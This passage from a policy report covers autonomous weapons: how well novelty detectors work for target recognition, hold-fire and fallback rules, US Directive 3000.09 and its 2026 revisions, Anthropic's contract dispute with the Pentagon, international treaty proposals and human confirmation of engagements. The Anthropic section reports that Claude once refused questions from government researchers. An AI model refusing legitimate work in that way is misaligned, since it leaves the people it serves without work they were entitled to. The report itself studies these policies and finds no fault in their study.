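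*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 networks trained on photographs. With the threshold again set to pass 95% of familiar images, the maximum class probability let through an average of 52.7% of unfamiliar ones, and the Mahalanobis score let through 42.5%. One reason for the Mahalanobis score's errors was that the overall size of the feature values varied much more than its formula assumes, so an image that produced small values was scored as familiar whatever it showed. Scaling every list of features to the same length before measuring the distance reduced the average to 34.9%.

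A more accurate network can be worse at detecting novelty. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, the original Mahalanobis score let through 58.2% with a network that was 87.1% accurate on familiar images, but 31.3% with one that was 84.5% accurate. *Open Horizons* (2025) reports an even wider spread on a different measure, how often a detector rates an unfamiliar input as stranger than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. The Mahalanobis score reached 87.7% with one network and 48% to 49% with two others. A designer therefore has to test each pairing of network and detector, and again after retraining.

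*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Mahalanobis distance is especially poor at catching unknowns that resemble known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. A new attack drone built like a common civilian model could present the same difficulty.

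Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies do not solve this. They trained one network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a different network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images improved its results on most novelty tests, but cut its accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%. That loss would outweigh the gain for a weapon that has to recognise the same vehicles in rain, dust and snow.

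Another approach averages several networks to measure uncertainty about the model itself. This uncertainty shrinks as engineers add familiar training data, even though unfamiliar objects are as likely to appear as before. Li and colleagues conclude that all these methods measure whether an object's features are unusual or its label is uncertain, not whether the object is new. Their argument is strongest for new objects that resemble those in the training data. The detectors often do catch inputs that are very different.

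When unfamiliar tracks are rare, most of the detector's flags can be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 65% of those and 5% of the rest, only about one flag in nine will be for an unfamiliar track.

Results in service could be worse, because researchers often choose the threshold after seeing how the familiar test examples score, whereas a fielded weapon's threshold must be set before such scores are available. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on recognising individual radio transmitters, therefore reports separate error rates for a threshold chosen on the test data and one fixed beforehand on other data. The threshold can also fit its own calibration examples too closely. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), the Mahalanobis score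 detected every new type of failure in a robot's inspection work, but was prone to this problem.

### Tests on military imagery

There is little public evidence from military sensors. The most informative test is by Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a defence contractor. They trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles, with heavy random noise added, and examined four of the networks closely. Their detector measured the distance from each new image to the nearest familiar one, and they set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of familiar images as unfamiliar.

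| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Vehicle identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3% to 1.6% | 93.7% to 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3% to 92.0% | 91.0% to 99.1% |
| Real, from similar angles | 15.8% to 32.1% | 69.0% to 87.2% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 81.6% to 95.6% | 26.3% to 80.7% |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | No correct answer |
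| Random noise | 100% | No correct answer |

The detector easily flagged images that looked nothing like radar pictures of vehicles, but it was much less useful for deciding when to trust the networks. It often flagged the clean simulated images as novel, although the networks identified almost all of them correctly. A weapon with this hold rule would not have acted on many correct labels.

The least accurate of the four networks misidentified 417 of the 1,345 real images taken from similar angles. The novelty check flagged 194 of these errors (47%) and missed the other 223, so a system that relied on the check to hold fire would have acted on those 223 wrong identifications. The check also flagged 212 images that the network had identified correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their novelty check is not a good proxy for whether a network can still perform its task.

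Rainey and colleagues used some of the real images to choose the amount of training noise, so accuracy on those images may be overstated, and the high-angle set had only 114 images of two vehicle types. They also did not test real military objects of a type missing from the training data, the case that matters most to an air-defence crew. The study of aircraft types mentioned earlier suggests that this case is harder, since unknown aircraft resembling known ones could pass a confidence threshold of 0.99.

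Other radar research helps only indirectly. *GEPC* (2026) treats patches of empty sea as familiar and any patch with a ship in it as novel, so it tests whether software can find a ship, not whether it can tell that the ship is of an unknown type. Rainey's real images came from MSTAR, and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the source of Shaya's newer images, warns that success on MSTAR does not show that recognition is solved, because the MSTAR images were collected in ideal conditions.

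According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), the US Army has compiled 600,000 visible and infrared images of people, military vehicles and civilian vehicles at different distances and angles. Researchers could use such a collection to test novelty detection by leaving one vehicle type out of training and measuring how often the detector flags it. Armed forces may have run similar tests on their own systems, but few detection and false-alarm rates for infrared have been published.

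### Holding fire or falling back on simpler rules

An offensive weapon can usually wait when it meets something unfamiliar, because its own side is seldom in immediate danger. A loitering munition can circle and look again, search elsewhere or abandon the mission, though it may lose a fleeting target or run out of fuel. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, reports that some existing weapons deactivate, cancel their mission or destroy themselves when they meet situations outside their programming.

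A defensive weapon may not be able to wait, because a ship that delays to learn what is approaching may be hit. The illustrative harm values used earlier put the firing threshold at 0.83 when referral is impossible. If the harm assigned to a missed threat rises from 20 to 200 because a crowded ship is at stake, the threshold falls to 0.33. The software's probability is unreliable for an unfamiliar object, so designers would have to estimate how often unknown objects on such a path turn out to be hostile. When a new weapon appears at the start of a war, they may have almost no evidence for that estimate.

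One alternative is to judge the object by its speed, heading and time to impact rather than its appearance. Radar can measure these without identifying the object, and they limit what it could be. For example, an object closing at three times the speed of sound is not an airliner. Designers can also test a rule based on these measurements more thoroughly than a recognition network, because it has only a few inputs and they can check its behaviour across the whole range of each.

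Friendly and civilian aircraft can also fit a simple rule, as the British Tornado did in 2003. A fallback should therefore be narrower than the normal rules and leave other holds in place, so that a friendly IFF reply or a protected air corridor still prevents a shot.

Speed is least useful for identifying slow drones, because they can fly at the same speed as a light aircraft, but they also tend to leave more time to respond. An object 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds at 300 metres per second and in two minutes at 50. A designer could therefore allow the fallback only for fast objects and refer slow ones to a person. This requires sensors that detect slow objects far enough away, since a small drone flying at 50 metres per second and first detected at 1 kilometre also arrives in 20 seconds.

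Fallback rules are easiest to justify when the target is a missile or something else with nobody on board. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that such targets might be an exception even to the strictest ethical view, under which a person must reason about every use of force. But if an object is unfamiliar, the software may be unable to tell whether anyone is on board. Speed and acceleration beyond what a crew could survive would rule out people on board in some cases, but in many others the uncertainty that triggered the hold would remain.

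A hold can apply to the whole battery or only to the flagged track. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar tracks, and its errors are independent, it has a 33% chance of flagging at least one of 40 familiar drones in a raid. A rule that stopped the whole battery after any flag would leave it idle in about a third of such raids. Holding fire only on the flagged track avoids this, but it would not stop fire when familiar tracks appear in a new combination.

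### When an opponent can exploit the hold

An opponent gains if defences reliably hold fire on unfamiliar threats, because a new type of weapon could then get past them even when they were able to shoot it down. Suppose a defence stops 90% of the attackers it fires at. If its novelty check holds fire on 65% of attackers of a new type, the defence will stop only about 32% of them. A better novelty check would let more of them through. If it recognised 95% of them as unfamiliar, the defence would stop fewer than 5%.

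Firing at everything unfamiliar encourages the opponent to send cheap decoys to use up interceptors, and it puts civilians in unusual aircraft in more danger. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an intelligent adversary could easily trick and defeat autonomous systems, which could not adapt to situations their programmers had not foreseen. Recognition software has improved since then, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, still lists new target types, unseen conditions and electronic jamming among the challenges a radar recognition system should be able to handle.

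More sensors can help if they measure different things. A drone with an unusual shape may look unfamiliar on camera but have an ordinary flight path on radar, and its radio signals may resemble those of a known type. The benefit depends on how the software combines the readings. If one unfamiliar reading is enough for a hold, each added sensor gives the opponent another way to trigger a hold. Requiring unfamiliar readings from several sensors makes this harder, but it also means fewer holds for objects that are new in only one respect.

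Referring a threat to a person makes the hold less predictable, and that person may have information the software lacks, such as a report that the enemy has a new drone. Boulanin and colleagues argue that in most foreseeable combat, a person would have to supervise the weapon to deal with situations it could not interpret. In the example above, if operators answered 80% of the referrals in time and approved nine in ten of the genuine threats among them, the defence would stop about 74% of the new attackers instead of 32%. That is still well below 90%, and the operators would also have to handle the false flags.

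Designers can also shorten the time a new weapon stays unfamiliar to the system. Lee and colleagues showed that their method can add a class without retraining the network, by calculating the average features of the new examples and updating the covariance matrix. Engineers might update a defence system this way after the first few attacks, but they would need examples whose identity someone had confirmed. They would also have to repeat the tests, because a badly chosen class could make the system fire on civilian aircraft when it would previously have held fire.

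The limits on target, area and time described earlier address the problem before the weapon meets anything unfamiliar. Boulanin and colleagues report that air-defence forces also use radar and radio to keep civilian aircraft and ships out of the area while the weapon is active. In a small zone that civilians have left, an unfamiliar object moving fast towards a ship is more likely to be hostile, so a commander has more reason to allow a fallback rule. The same object over a busy shipping lane might have to trigger a hold.

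These limits work only while the conditions they depend on last. Armed forces used fences and warning signs to keep civilians out of minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these measures were ineffective, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. If someone notices in time that an airliner has strayed into the zone, an air-defence crew can at least switch off its fallback rule.

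## What policies and laws require of human confirmation

No treaty expressly requires a person to confirm every engagement by an autonomous weapon, and neither does the main American policy. Most official rules require something looser, such as human judgement, supervision or responsibility, and leave armed forces to decide whether that means confirmation, a veto or prior authorisation.

### Directive 3000.09

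The American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive with the same number and title. The current directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The main requirement in both editions is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither edition explains what level is appropriate. A commander who chooses a target type, an area of sea and a time window before launching a weapon has exercised judgement, and so has an operator who approves each shot. Which of these is enough depends on the weapon and on the officials who review it.

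The directive does not require a person to confirm each engagement. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system matches the one used here, and it sets out how such a weapon can be approved. That process would have no purpose if every engagement needed a person's consent.

The rule for semi-autonomous weapons comes closer to requiring confirmation, because these weapons may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon told to attack any tank of a certain model is therefore still autonomous.

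Even then, the operator may not approve the moment of firing. A semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify possible targets, rank those the operator selects and control when it fires. If an operator selects an army lorry and the weapon waits three minutes for a clear shot, a bus may have pulled up beside the lorry. The operator's approval didn't cover the risk to the bus, so the weapon would still need a separate hold rule for civilian harm.

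Homing missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures designed to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. It would therefore not cover CAPTOR, the torpedo-releasing mine described earlier, even though CAPTOR selected its own targets.

### The duty to stop or ask

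The directive does contain one explicit hold rule. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and within other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack radars inside a square 10 kilometres across, for no more than 30 minutes. If the munition finds a radar in the 29th minute but cannot reach it until the 32nd, it must break off the attack or request operator input before continuing. The same applies if it would have to follow a mobile radar out of the square.

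Doubt about a target's identity triggers this clause only if the commander or designer has made a certain level of confidence one of the weapon's operational constraints. A limit on expected casualties or a hold on unfamiliar inputs could come under the clause in the same way, but the directive sets no figure for any of them.

It also does not specify how reliable the hold must be, or give numbers for the trade-off between wrong engagements and missed threats. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as required, and a senior research official oversees the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

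### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The two editions look alike, but several small changes affect when a weapon must stop and who checks that it will.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the stop-or-ask clause | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| What the weapon must do before continuing | "Seek" operator input | "Obtain" operator input |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves as required | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
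| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those that defend crewed bases and platforms, and do not select people as targets | Those that engage only materiel targets, now including some that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver of senior review in urgent need | Possible, but not for the legal review | Possible, with no exception stated |

The added limit on area matters for weapons like the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, whose possible search area grew as it flew. A time limit restricts that area only indirectly. With an area limit as well, a commander can exclude a shipping lane that the missile might otherwise reach within the time limit.

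Under the 2012 wording, which used "seek", a weapon that sent a request, received no reply and continued could arguably have complied. The 2023 edition replaced "seek" with "obtain", so the weapon must now receive a reply. However, it also omits a clause that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators.

The newer edition also requires the controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot shoot-down of an American F/A-18 in 2003 shows why this is needed, because it followed an order that nobody meant as approval to fire.

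### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and again before armed forces receive them. In the first review, these officials verify that the design allows human judgement and includes the required ability to stop or ask for human input. Since 2023, they have also had to verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

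Before the weapon enters service, the officials must see evidence that trained operators can exercise that judgement in practice. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings can require a new review. This rule is sensible for recognition networks because they need new tests after retraining.

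Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The operator therefore has a veto, which the directive accepts for cases in which waiting for approval could let a missile through. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people, but it requires the senior review for them even when an operator supervises them.

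In cases of urgent military need, any one of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive that review. As written, the waiver does not cover the duty to allow human judgement or the stop-or-ask clause, and a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews. But the three reviewing officials would no longer have to verify compliance before the weapon reached its users. How much this weakens the safeguards would depend on the remaining testing and on the service that urgently wanted the weapon.

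### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg News revealed in June in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the article, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. The chapter also says that the speed of war and enemies' use of AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

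In this report's terms, that would be a move from confirmation towards a veto. However, the chapter describes what the armed forces may need in future and does not authorise a particular weapon. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If this statement covers all American weapons, it is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. It may be accurate if the official meant only newer AI tools or did not count intercepting a missile as a critical operational decision. As a press statement about present practice, it does not bind future commanders.

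The directive is also due to change. On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered an updated version within 90 days to account for advances in AI. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for faster military use of AI while acknowledging the need for oversight of autonomous weapons. The memorandum also directs the department to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. A weapon could meet this requirement without anyone confirming its shots if a commander with the right authority had approved its use in advance.

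The deadline fell on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the best public guide to its policy. The replacement may have to settle what the policy covers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need an update because people still cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

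### The Senate's proposal

Congress could turn some of this policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific duties, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out:

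- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and must receive enough data to do so.
- They must have a way to intervene or terminate its operation, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The department must maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The first two would guarantee the technical means for a veto but would not require confirmation, so a weapon could still fire on its own as long as an operator could watch and stop it. A veto is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it, and the published account of the provisions gives no minimum. The rules could still prohibit some weapons that nobody can contact after launch, depending on how the final text defines supervision.

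The requirement to keep records would help investigators. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, a log of the IFF queries, the replies and the criteria used to label the aircraft a missile could have settled much of the argument over the incident. Records would also let engineers check whether a hold rule had failed to trigger or had been overridden.

Near misses are valuable because wrong engagements are rare. If the Navy counted only destroyed aircraft, it would leave out the second shot from USS Gettysburg, which narrowly missed a friendly jet, although the decision to fire was just as wrong. A repository could also reveal the same fault in several units before it killed anyone. That depends on crews reporting their mistakes, which they may be reluctant to do if the report could end a career.

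The draft would write the existing senior review into law and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. That cut would make it hard to run the tens of thousands of simulated trials needed to show a very low error rate.

The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee was not trying to slow their adoption. The provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the committee's text.

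These rules have not become law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill in mid-November as still awaiting negotiation and passage, with uncertain prospects. It was apparently unfinished in early December. If the present Congress does not pass it, the rules may return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the committee from January.

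The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports a plan to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

A software supplier can also try to limit autonomy through its contract terms. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, asked for assurances in its Pentagon contract that the armed forces would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

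The two positions differ because lawful use is broader than use with human confirmation. An "any lawful use" clause would permit Claude in a weapon that fires without confirmation, if the weapon met the other legal requirements. What the clause permits would also change automatically with any later change in policy, whereas a contractual bar would remain until both sides agreed to remove it.

The Pentagon's main practical objection is that a supplier should not be able to interfere with military operations. If software refused a task during a battle, people could die while officers argued with the company about its terms. But if commanders know about a written limit beforehand, they can plan to use another system, which they can't do when a model unexpectedly refuses to work. The limit would also need to define "fully autonomous" carefully, since the term might or might not include a defensive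 weapon that an operator can stop.

The dispute became public in February 2026. On 3 March Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results so far conflict.

In August a federal district court in California found the designation under one law unlawful. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges read the first law as requiring the supplier to have a bad motive, while the appeals court majority read the second as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

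The appeals court considered evidence that Claude had once refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would breach its terms. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that the company might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but considered its motives irrelevant. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the entire federal government.

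The decision also leaves open whether autonomous weapons should require human confirmation, because the case concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear it. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

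### Proposals for international rules

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants humans to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

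These proposals also wouldn't require human confirmation for every attack. A ship's defensive gun could still fire at missiles without approval for each one if the crew supervised it and it met the other limits. A loitering munition that selected individual soldiers by itself would be illegal even under supervision. If a person selected each soldier, the prohibition probably wouldn't apply, so the proposals would in practice come close to requiring confirmation for weapons aimed at people.

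Governments have discussed the subject mainly in an expert group in Geneva, set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 it agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and that they should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

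The group then received a mandate to draft elements of an international instrument whose form was left open. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording would allow systems to require human confirmation in a city and only the option of a human veto at sea, but each state would decide what a given context requires.

In November 2026, the Convention's review conference received the elements the group had agreed on. It extended the mandate for the talks by two years but did not settle whether the result should be legally binding. A month earlier, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions can show how much support a treaty has and open talks to states outside the Convention, but they do not themselves require anyone to confirm an engagement.

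### States that consider existing law sufficient

Several military powers argue that a new treaty is unnecessary. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and many states already have to review new weapons for legality. On this view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a tractor already breaks the law. These states also fear that rules written for today's technology could ban a future weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a human crew.

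Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law specifies what an attack must achieve but contains little on how much people must do to achieve it. Two commanders could both claim to have taken all feasible precautions, even if one approved each target and the other set a search area six hours before the attack. A new rule could settle which of these is enough. Its drafters would still have to address the practical argument that requiring confirmation sometimes makes civilians less safe, for instance when a defensive system waiting for confirmation fails to stop a missile heading for a town.

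The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rules out weapons that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, but does not support a new treaty. Human involvement may be real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon operates. The policy therefore allows confirmation, a veto or prior authorisation, depending on what officials consider appropriate for a particular weapon.

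China has expressed support for a ban, but only on a narrow category of weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva group describes unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, involve no human control throughout their mission, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper places weapons that people can suspend at any time in an acceptable category. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the ban would cover only weapons that very few armed forces would want. An off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon, even if it did not require human approval to attack.

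Russia opposes a new binding treaty and voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject in 2024. In its submissions to the Geneva group, Russia accepts that people should be able to change a weapon's mode or deactivate it, but it would leave the form of control to each state and maintains that direct control by an operator is not the only option. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than human operators and so reduce accidental harm to civilians. That may be true of some tasks, but others could check this claim about a particular weapon only if the state making it published test results.

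### One rule for every weapon, or several

The simplest rule to state would be uniform confirmation, under which no autonomous weapon could fire until a person had approved that engagement. This would prevent governments from relabelling weak supervision as "appropriate", and an inspector or court could at least ask who approved a given shot. The rule's weakness is that fast attacks may leave too little time for approval. If missiles arrive 20 seconds after detection, as in the earlier example, a crew facing dozens of them could have less than a second for each.

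In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose that a person should be able to prevent a malfunction from causing unlawful harm, be accountable for the attack, and make the moral decisions about people's lives. In their scheme, the amount of human control this requires can vary with the weapon, its target and its surroundings.

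The roboticist Noel Sharkey describes five levels of human control over attacks. At the strictest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting the attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets suggested by software. At the third, the software selects a target and a person must approve it. This is the most minimal form of confirmation, since the person may do no more than agree with the software. At the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, no person is involved.

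Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the two strictest levels are the default for every weapon, and states must agree internationally on any exception. A possible exception is a purely defensive system that fires at incoming missiles or shells, where a human veto might be enough. A state that wanted looser control would have to persuade other states that its weapon belonged in an agreed exception, whereas Directive 3000.09 lets the US Defense Department decide what is appropriate.

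States might never agree on the exceptions, and the strict default would then either leave some defences unusable or lead governments to ignore the rule. States would also have trouble checking one another's compliance, because a weapon with a confirmation mode and an automatic mode looks the same from outside in either mode, and its crew can switch between them in seconds. Inspectors might need access to software and engagement records that armed forces keep secret.

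The exceptions can also fail during an engagement if the system misidentifies a target. An exception for incoming missiles would have allowed looser human control over the Patriot battery whose software mistook the British Tornado for a missile. States could reduce this risk by making the exception depend on the airspace as well as the target. A battery could then fire unless a human vetoed it during a missile raid over a closed zone, but would need human confirmation whenever friendly or civilian aircraft were nearby.

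## How well humans confirm: time, workload and trust in the machine

A confirmation requirement leaves the decision to fire to a person, who can still get it wrong. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

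Boulanin and colleagues classify the shoot-down as a case of under-trust (the opposite of automation bias), in which people ignore or override correct information from a machine. They attribute under-trust to too many false alarms and to displays that are easy to misread. If a crew misreads an altitude, the remedy is a clearer display, but if it disbelieves correct data, it needs a better sense of when to trust the system.

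### What a referral has to show

The US Navy responded to the shoot-down with a research programme on decisions under stress. In its early tests, experienced warship teams mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first impression of a track after new information contradicted it. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display designed to prevent these errors. An arrow beside each track shows whether its altitude is rising or falling, and a side view replays the track's movements whenever an officer selects it.

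One panel, called "Basis for Assessment", lists the evidence for and against the current label, what is unknown, and what an officer has to assume to accept the label. For example, labeling an aircraft a threat may require assuming that it carries a weapon. An officer who sees that assumption can send a friendly aircraft to check it.

An operator who receives a referral from an automatic hold needs much the same information, plus the reason for the hold and the time available. The example below is invented and uses the earlier illustrative firing threshold of 0.98.

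| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Rule that triggered | Uncertain identity: the probability that the track is hostile is 0.90, below the firing threshold of 0.98 |
| Evidence for "hostile" | No IFF reply, outside every flight corridor, heading for the air base |
| Evidence against | Speed and descent match a jet preparing to land |
| Missing | No camera image, and the data link has been down for 12 minutes |
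| Time left | 70 seconds until the last chance to intercept |
| Default | Hold fire if nobody answers |

A bare "approve" button might show only the track number, the word "hostile" and the score, which would give the operator little basis for agreeing or disagreeing. With the fuller version, the operator can see that the broken data link may be hiding a friendly aircraft's position report, and can use some of the 70 seconds to call the air base and ask whether a jet is due.

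An operator who knows which rule triggered the hold can tell which question to answer. A camera image could resolve doubt about an aircraft's identity, but it would not help if the machine had stopped because wreckage might fall on a town. The operator also has to know the default to tell whether hesitating will stop the shot or allow it.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to require that operators receive enough understandable information about how the machine processed its data, and an account of why it recommends an action. This would help to separate real control from what they call perfunctory control. But an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective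 designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently.

The Navy tested an earlier version of its prototype with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team completed two scenarios with the display and two without it, all involving many ambiguous tracks in a short time. With the display, teams needed less discussion to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical tracks early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues could not measure the effect of individual panels, so the experiment does not show that listing evidence for and against a label improves decisions. The increase in defensive actions also does not show that teams made fewer wrong engagements.

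### Why the reviewer's evidence must be independent

Suppose a machine nominates 200 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2, while one who sees only the evidence that caused the machine's errors might catch 20%, leaving 8. In both cases the records would show that a person had checked every target.

Reviewers also reject some proper targets. The table assumes that both reviewers reject 10% of them, and uses the earlier penalties of 100 for a wrong engagement and 20 for a missed threat. It includes no penalty for the reviewers' time.

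| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Proper targets rejected | Correct decisions | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Has independent evidence | 2 | 19 | 89.5% | 580 |
| Sees only the machine's evidence | 8 | 19 | 86.5% | 1,180 |

The person who approves everything has the highest share of correct decisions, because 95% of the nominations were correct. An armed force that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would therefore reward them for not checking. It needs to measure separately how many wrong nominations they catch and how many correct ones they reject.

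The third reviewer is worse than no reviewer. On these figures, a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors is worth having only if they reject fewer than about 5% of proper targets.

A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If two independent reviewers each catch 80% of errors, they will both miss an average of 0.4 out of 10. If the same misleading picture fools both in the same cases, they will both miss 2. The second person needs a different source of information, such as a camera on another vehicle, a call to air traffic control or a recent report from troops nearby. Even separate observers may not be independent if they all expect an attack, as Ramos found in Afghanistan when his snipers and machine-gunners agreed.

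Designers can also protect an operator's independent judgement, for example by having the operator label the track from the raw evidence before seeing the software's label and score. A disagreement would prompt a closer look. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, so it is easier to use for a planned strike than against an incoming missile.

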